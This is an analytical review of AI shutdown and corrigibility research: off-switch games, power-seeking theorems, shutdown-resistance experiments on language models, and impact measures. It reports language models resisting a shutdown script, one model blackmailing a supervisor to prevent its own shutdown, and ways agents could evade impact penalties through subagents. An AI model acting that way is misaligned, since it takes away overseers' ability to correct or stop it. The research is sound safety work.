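In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. Russell co-wrote both the original paper and this correction.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

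| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human then refuses to run it on version 1.0, where its average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives the pair an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, even though in a quarter of cases the assistant runs code that a fully informed human would have stopped.

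Letting the assistant tell the human which type of code it has solves the problem in this example, because the human can then make every decision correctly and the game is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also construct games with a limited channel in which adding one possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

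Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking under the best policy, and the value of the game rises from 1 to 1.33.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids shutdown only when this maximises the human's payoff is not always desirable, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human cares about. That is a good reason to value deference for its own sake, and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) accordingly ranks safety objectives above the task reward. Garber and colleagues state their result accurately in the abstract, with the qualification "in optimal play". They leave open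 whether examples like theirs are common in practice.

### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the theorem's assumptions about the robot's reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their argument "exactly analogous" to a classic result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. I. J. Good proved a version of that result in 1967 for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that real AI agents may not meet either condition. Designers might want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes prefer to refuse free information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent with any doubt about its own updating will do best to refuse free information in some situations. Neth shows that the guarantee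 can fail, but does not show how often it would.

Neth's other argument concerns misleading answers. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The inequality of Wängberg and colleagues gives the same threshold. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

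Neth adds that learning from someone is different from deferring to them. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. This undermines a main attraction of the off-switch game, that designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly because the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead. Milli and colleagues' defence of disobedience applies only if they do. Neth also answers the objection that such failures might be rare, arguing that people often give misleading signals about what they want and that a single failure could be irreversible.

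Neth writes in the abstract that, in the original game, uncertainty about human preferences makes AI agents "always defer to humans". That fits the first theorem in the original paper but not the paper's second half, where the robot sometimes overrules an erratic human. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) counts the game among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown need not be hard, and discusses Thornley's theorem on the other side. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the result with its main conditions: the agent's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the human's decisions must be reasonably rational, and the agent must have no other way to get the same information.

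## Theorems that predict power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

The off-switch game describes robots that accept shutdown. Several other theorems describe agents that avoid it, and a small example shows the reasoning. An agent chooses between shutdown and three other end states, A, B and C, and stays for ever in the one it chooses. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal a quarter of the time.

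Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a general theory on this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that most intelligent agents will pursue certain means, such as survival or money, because these help with so many goals. Sceptics had replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines.

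### Counting by swapping rewards

The rewards need not be random. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10, A 5, B 2 and C 1, so shutting down is optimal. If we swap shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C, shutting down is no longer optimal. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible arrangements of these numbers, and the same is true of any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such arrangements the orbit of a reward function. By optimal policies "tend to" do X rather than Y, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour X as favour Y, so "most" can mean exactly half. The proof relies on a way to relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after choosing Y matches something it could do after choosing X. Applying this relabelling to any reward function that favours Y produces one that favours X. Different reward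 functions produce different results, so those that favour Y cannot be in the majority.

This count weights every arrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### What counts as power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with this formula:

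POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In the example with four exits, A, B and C give the agent no more power than shutdown does, because it can never leave any of them. This changes if A, B and C are behind a doorway and every reward is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The POWER of the shutdown state is then 1/2, the average of one draw, and the POWER of the doorway is 3/4, the average of the best of three. An agent that goes through the doorway "seeks power" in this sense, although it has gained no resources and no control over anybody, since the example contains no other agents.

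The doorway also makes the discount factor matter, because the agent collects the doorway's own reward before it reaches A, B or C. Shutting down is now optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/4, which is close to a quarter for a patient agent and close to a half for one that cares only about the next step. Turner and colleagues prove their general result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, for which one step through a doorway makes no difference. They also prove results for every discount factor, but these require a closer match between the two sets of options, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy.

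The title states no conditions, but the paper's appendix contains a counterexample to the unconditional claim. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

The abstract is much more careful. The authors limit the claim to optimal policies in MDPs with "certain environmental symmetries" and mention that one of the two results is about average reward. They do not explain that "most" refers to a count of permutations or that "power" means having good options, so a reader could easily take "power over the environment" in its everyday sense.

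The discussion section of "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" goes beyond the paper's theorems. It says that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", although no theorem in the paper includes a human who might try. The paper also conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledges that it is not yet formally understood when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. The section closes by cautioning that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

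### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They assume only that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as a utility function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

One of their examples is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes. A ghost kills him at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. If the agent controlling him maximises utility, and death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, it chooses death. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes it choose survival. Every assignment of utilities that leads to death has two such partners, so at least twice as many assignments lead to survival. In general, if n different swaps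 each redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another, and no two of them ever produce the same assignment, then at least n times as many assignments favour the second set as favour the first.

Very crude agents meet the condition, including one that picks outcomes at random and one that chooses death only when a dial numbered 1 to 6 is set to 1. An agent that chooses death at every setting does not meet it. For optimal agents, Turner and Tadepalli's new theorem also raises the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown in the main example from 2021, from a half to three-quarters, as in the example with four exits.

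A drawback of this generality is that the prediction depends on how the person applying the theorem divides up the outcomes, because the agent is predicted to favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the start of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five possible moves. If a setting redirects it from one move to another, it will tend not to choose "down", because there are four other moves. Suppose "down" is the only move that keeps the agent alive. Someone counting moves would then predict that it will usually die, while someone counting the rooms it could later reach would predict that it will usually choose "down" and live. Anyone who wants to predict survival therefore needs evidence that training redirects an agent among long-term outcomes.

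Turner and Tadepalli think that training will increasingly do this as systems improve, but they label it speculation. Their abstract ends by warning that retargetable training procedures "may train real-world agents which seek power over humans". "May" is justified, but "over humans" goes beyond the theorem, which compares sets of outcomes and does not include people.

### Turner's revision

Turner had doubts about the underlying picture even before the second paper. While discussing attainable utility preservation, an impact measure, in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner called objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a transformative AI.

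Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* strongly disputes a more specific assumption, the common expectation that a very capable system trained on a reward will try to maximise it. In the policy-gradient methods that the essay covers, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training, and the trained network may pursue something else. If it does, we cannot use a theorem about which policies maximise a reward function to predict what the trained system will do.

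Turner and colleagues later added a footnote to the 2021 paper, missing from some copies, stating that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They consider this assumption roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others. Turner and Tadepalli included a similar footnote in their paper. Turner has since called the optimal-policy frame misleading for alignment and expressed regret about thousands of hours spent proving power-seeking theorems.

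Turner still defends the mathematics, and thinks the 2022 paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents because it does not assume optimality. Turner also still thinks it describes the default incentives of systems that choose actions for their consequences, such as how many diamonds each action would produce. But Turner now rejects the step from "most settings lead to X" to "training will probably produce X". Similar counting would imply that neural networks always fail on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere. In practice, trained networks often do well on new data.

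### Adding the training process

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply the missing step. They consider an agent that has learned a goal from its training, and they represent this goal as a reward function. The goal need not be the one its designers intended, but it must make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. After training, the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and can reach only states it never saw in training.

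Suppose that shutting down pays a reward once, while carrying on leads to a state that the agent can revisit. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a visit at every step, each unit of reward in that state is worth 10 in total. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take a learned goal that favours shutdown. For example, shutdown pays 12 and the other state pays 1 per visit, so the totals are 12 and 10.
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown now pays 1 and the other state is worth 120, so the agent carries on.
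3. The swap affects only states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training data exactly as well as the old one.
4. If the agent can reach n such revisitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With 9 revisitable states, the share is at least 90%. To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. They state this assumption in the introduction and the conclusion, along with five others. The title's "can be" is accurate, but the abstract's "likely" depends on the uniform draw. In the abstract, they refer to "some simplifying assumptions" and say that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible set, without mentioning that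 the draw is uniform.

The guaranteed share depends on goals being drawn uniformly. If training instead makes each shutdown-favouring goal k times as likely as each of its partners, the share falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + k). With 9 revisitable states, it is 50% when k is 9 and 10% when k is 81. The guaranteed share therefore stays high under a mild bias towards goals that favour shutdown, but not under the strong bias that safety training is meant to produce.

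The result also depends on another assumption on their list, that no reward is negative. If each visit to a state instead gives the agent a reward of −1, and it visits shutdown only once, then shutting down gives a total of −1 and carrying on gives −10, so the same agent shuts down at once.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the uniform draw. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never faced that choice, and adding more ways to misbehave does not make theft much more likely. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, which seems right as a general description. Krakovna and Kramar's own illustration also counts against uniformity. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still went to the end when researchers moved the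 coin, and ignored the coin itself. The agents had learned an unintended goal, which is the danger Krakovna and Kramar describe, but the goal was simple and systematic, and a uniform draw over every compatible reward would have been very unlikely to select it.

### Thornley's theorem and a proposed remedy

In a 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, Elliott Thornley derived resistance to shutdown from conditions on an agent's preferences, without counting reward functions. The agent is in a state where it can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent its being pressed, or press it. Thorstad lists six conditions:

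- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so they never run in a circle;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better outcome;
- it does not mind shifting probability between prospects that it likes equally;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards;
- it cares only about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

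Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers the opposite. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance of a press is 10% if it interferes, 50% if it does nothing and 90% if it presses the button. Interfering then has an expected value of 9.4, doing nothing 7 and pressing 4.6. If we swap the values, pressing becomes the best choice. Doing nothing is never the best choice unless the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's abstract matches the theorem because it limits the claim to agents that satisfy the conditions.

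Thorstad accepts the proof but thinks it describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down can change what an AI prefers, much as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes will see ignoring it as bad in itself.

The first reply is the off-switch game's argument, and it fails in the same way if the agent is confident enough in its own judgement. The second amounts to giving up Thornley's last condition, which is one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how hard that is in practice. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that this specific aversion is necessary only if the agent is already willing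 to cause a catastrophe and to ignore requests to stop.

As a remedy, Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in a five-step run, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and four colleagues trained agents in small gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can lengthen the run by moving onto a button. They designed a reward to encourage two properties. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available run lengths. "Usefulness" compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

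Thorstad objects that the second measure hides a loss. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows two. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets two coins. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5, yet its Usefulness is perfect. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss is real, but it comes from the same indifference that is meant to stop the agent from fighting for a longer run. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, which experiments in coin-collecting gridworlds cannot show.

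### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Some people use the power-seeking theorems to support the argument that advanced AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this argument requires not only that power is useful, but also that many intelligent agents will pursue it so far that success would be catastrophic. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught. Similarly, an agent can seek POWER, in the 2021 sense, in order to save the whales. The theorems do not establish the further claim about catastrophic pursuit of power, and Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture to connect them to it.

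The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has examined what follows from assuming very little about what an AI wants. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only tendencies to keep options open, preserve current goals and leave less to chance. This partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow adds that disempowering people might remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options open from a drive to make them as secure as possible.

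Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises two further objections. One is that counting permutations is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most permutations of a decent person's values would favour a crime, but that does not make the person likely to commit one. A defender could reply that the count describes our uncertainty about which values a system will end up with, not the system's psychology. That is a fair reading of the theorems, but the defender must then show that training selects values in roughly the way the count assumes, which Turner now doubts as well.

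The other objection concerns how we describe shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all of it as equivalent to being switched off, in which case counting states was the wrong method.

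The example with four exits has the same weakness. Suppose we describe the switched-off machine as seven states, according to what remains in its memory, and draw a separate reward for each. Shutting down is now optimal 70% of the time, although the machine has not changed. The best reply is that people mostly give machines goals about the outside world, and a machine that is off makes no paperclips, whatever is in its memory. I think most readers who find the 2021 result plausible are relying on something like this. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about the content of goals that is not part of the theorem.

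Thorstad also argues that systems able to overpower humanity would understand why they should not. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can describe a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad's 2024 paper had separated moral understanding from moral motivation, and motivation is what matters here.

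*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. The thesis may predict more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That case matters most to the argument for catastrophic risk, which the paper does not try to defend in full.

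### How later papers restate the theorem

Researchers who cite the 2021 theorem often drop some of its conditions. In their abstract, Turner and Tadepalli say that in fully observable environments, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". They keep the optimality condition but leave out the symmetries the theorem requires. In an appendix they state the result exactly, as conditions under which at least half of every orbit favours power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar drop more of the conditions, writing that most reward functions "incentivize reinforcement learning agents to take power-seeking actions", but they immediately add that this does not imply that a trained agent will seek power.

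Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the 2021 abstract almost unchanged but alters a sentence about scope. The authors had expected future work to extend the theory to "learned, real-world policies", and Turner now says that the next chapter does this. His claim is too strong if it means that the mathematics covers real trained systems, since Turner and Tadepalli still called the link to advanced trained agents speculation.

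Thorstad, the theorem's most persistent critic, overstates its scope. The main example from 2021 lets an agent shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Thorstad writes that, at any discount rate, going left is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards among the states as shutting down. Turner and colleagues do not prove this, and it is false. Suppose every state is worth 1 except for one state worth 0. To go left, the agent must pass through the room's entrance and then keep visiting a particular state inside. If the zero falls on either of those two states, shutting down is optimal and going left is not. The reverse holds only if the zero falls on the shutdown state. For this reward function, shutting down is therefore optimal in one more arrangement than going left, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Thorstad's objections do not depend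 on the discount rate, so the mistake does not affect them.

### Shutdown experiments on language models

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to shutdown experimentally in thirteen language models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

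Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they made clear that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In a 2025 follow-up with three leading models, they strengthened the shutdown instruction by explaining that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next task. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more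 when told this, so the original behaviour looks more like an attempt to finish the assigned task.

In another experiment, with a more alarming result, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

These results show that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. As Thorstad points out, none of the maths tasks involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do if continuing would be catastrophic. The results also can't support the word "most" in the power-seeking theorems, which refers to the possible settings of a training process, because thirteen finished models are not a random sample of those settings. To test Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, researchers would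 have to train many agents on the same task, put each in a situation unlike anything in its training, and count how many avoid shutdown.

The experiments bear more directly on Thornley's last condition, that an agent cares only about the results of tampering. An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance from around 90% to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, so both models seem to give weight to the instruction itself. That favours Thorstad's reply for those two models in that task. Grok 4's 72% resistance rate shows that developers cannot assume every model will respond the same way.

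## Impact measures and the meaning of "low impact"

Turner's power-seeking theorems grew out of the question of why a penalty Turner designed in 2019 worked. The penalty made simulated agents avoid breaking things, although it contained almost no information about what people wanted to keep intact. Turner later told AXRP that there was no formal explanation for this at the time.

An impact measure is a penalty meant to discourage harmful side effects without requiring designers to list them. Designers who reward a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its way, and they cannot list every object it should leave alone. Ideally, the penalty is high enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase to cross the room a second faster, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

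### States the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the agent's reward at every step. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Their measure, relative reachability, is

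d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot, so d is the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach. Another version also counts how long the agent would take to get there.

Two vases, each intact or broken, give four states. Breaking the first vase rules out the two states in which it is intact, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one of the four states reachable, so d is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to avoid breaking the other.

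Relative reachability improves on this, but it quickly becomes less sensitive to further damage. With 100 vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty. After ten are broken, breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could help, but the measure would then depend on human preferences, which it was meant to avoid.

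### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
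| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores effects that arrive later |

An agent that tries to preserve the starting state has a reason to stop a person from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible. If the agent saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, the inaction baseline counts the intact vase as a lasting disturbance, which gives the agent a reason to put the vase back where it will break. The stepwise baseline removes that reason by penalizing each action only once. To catch delayed effects, the designer can add rollouts, which simulate doing nothing for a while after the action and compare the result with skipping the action and doing nothing throughout.

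Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on Q-learning agents in small gridworlds, training for 10,000 episodes with 20 random seeds. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both conveyor-belt failures and kept the agent from pushing a box into a corner. The agents had a perfect simulator of the effects of doing nothing. For each penalty in each gridworld, the researchers picked the best of eight values of β using a hidden score that represented the designer's true preferences. A designer with a new task would not have that score, so the results show that a good setting exists but not how to find it.

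### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued that auxiliary goal perfectly from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

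PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|,

summed over the auxiliary goals. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / Σ Q(s, ∅),

where R is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a crate blocks the agent's way, and three auxiliary goals have these invented Q-values:

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
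| Push the crate into a corner | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Push the crate aside | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Dividing by the 20 in the first row and multiplying by the paper's default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.335 for the corner and 0.05 for pushing the crate aside. Reaching the goal square earns 1, but it also ends the episode, which removes every auxiliary ability and adds a penalty of 0.67. Ignoring discounting and the small penalties for ordinary steps, the corner route totals −0.005 and the other route 0.28. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never walks to the goal.

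The penalty counts gains as well as losses, as with goal 3. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also impede changes people want.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, although five were enough. An ordinary Q-learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full AUP agent passed all five tests. Relative reachability passed three when it used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains as well.

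The follow-up work used SafeLife, a set of larger game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary goal was enough there. The researchers derived it by training a network to compress what the agent saw into one number. Turner also said that the penalised agent still completed its tasks and sometimes earned more of the original reward than an agent trained on that reward alone.

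### What the two papers prove

These results about behaviour are not theorems. Turner and colleagues prove that the values learned by Q-learning with the AUP penalty converge, given a finite world and endless exploration. They also prove that rescaling the rewards in certain ways does not change the best policy. The convergence theorem holds for any finite set of auxiliary goals and any λ of at least 0, including λ = 0, which removes the penalty.

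Another problem is that the theorem covers agents that learn by Q-learning, not the agent that passed all five tests, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The Q-learning agent disabled its off switch. In that test, an agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so the one-step penalty for disabling it immediately is small. The paper puts this penalty at 1, although by its own definitions it should be 0, since the agent stays on in both cases. A comparison with actual shutdown would give about 250. The Q-learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was greater than 1, and with that setting it would not walk to the goal in the other gridworlds.

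The abstract states that AUP "induces conservative, effective behavior" without mentioning that the evidence comes from five gridworlds. The paper uses "conservative" to mean pursuing one goal while preserving the ability to pursue others, which is close to a description of the penalty itself. The abstract gives the example of a factory robot breaking expensive equipment, so its readers will probably take the word in its everyday sense. The introduction adds that avoiding high-impact actions will "greatly increase the chance" that the agent can still pursue the correct goal, but no theorem in the paper shows this. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the abstract's claim in 2022.

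Krakovna and colleagues were more careful, claiming in their abstract only to show empirically that the method avoids "the given undesirable incentives". Their proofs relate different definitions of reachability to one another. They write that they do not claim a complete solution, and they list theoretical work on bad incentives as future work.

### Ways around the penalty

Doing nothing is not always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Daniel Filan raised another example on AXRP, in which an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase is part of the default once the door is open, so closing the door counts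 as impact. Rollouts penalize the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and again when it saves the vase by closing the door. Turner did not have a clean solution to this problem.

The choice of auxiliary goals also affects what is measured. Filan pointed out that random goals about the position of every air molecule would measure something quite different from goals about temperature and pressure. Turner suggested stating the auxiliary goals in the same format as the main one, which seems sensible but requires the designer to supply a suitable way of describing the world.

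The formula can also give the same penalty for a large gain in capability as for a small one. Suppose the auxiliary goals yield reward only after the agent reaches a distant store of resources. If the agent steps towards the store instead of standing still, it gets there one step sooner. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, this raises each Q-value by about 0.4%, so the penalty for the step is about 0.0027. The penalties for a walk of 100 steps add up to about 0.27, whether the store makes the agent slightly more capable or a thousand times more capable. They reflect the time saved, because the Q-values already include the reward from collecting the resources later. Rollouts don't help if the store stays available.

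Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the interruptibility paper, objected that an agent could use a subagent to avoid the AUP penalty. AUP measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a second machine to pursue its main goal without penalty, then restrict itself so that its own abilities stay close to the baseline. The penalty does apply to building the machine, but it matters only if building the machine noticeably changes the agent's own abilities. Even then, the stepwise baseline penalizes the construction only once, however long the machine runs.

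Filan also asked why the penalty should track the robot's abilities when side effects matter because of what people lose. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's, and that if people can still correct the robot, its abilities put a rough lower limit on what they can achieve through it. The reply therefore depends on people staying in control of the robot. Nayebi's 2025 framework for corrigible agents uses a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs.

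In 2021, Turner still thought impact measures could keep ordinary robots from breaking things, but was less hopeful about using them on very powerful systems. Even with a perfect measure, developers would have to decide how much impact to allow, and competition would push them to allow more. AUP also does not address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for, and Turner considered that problem more pressing. Turner warned against calling a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. The penalty might make the agent accept being switched off, but would do little to stop the agent from manipulating people unless manipulating them was a way to gain power.

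### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits an agent without measuring impact, and there is a theorem about the harm it can cause. The designer chooses a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, whereas a maximiser would pick the action with the highest expected utility.

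The quantilizer chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for every kind of harm that is never negative, including kinds nobody has thought to write down.

If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and one causes a disaster, the base distribution's risk is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten highest-ranked plans, so its risk is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit if the disastrous plan is among the ten. If that plan ranks first, a maximiser picks it every time.

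The quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. If 2% of the plans in that distribution are disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends its theorem to quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution over outcomes, so a quantilizer with that base still tends to favour the larger set of outcomes.

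Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.001 under the base distribution, so that the base distribution produces the disaster once in a billion tries. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately to each choice can produce it once in a thousand tries. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises the method to repeated decisions if the costs are assumed to be independent.

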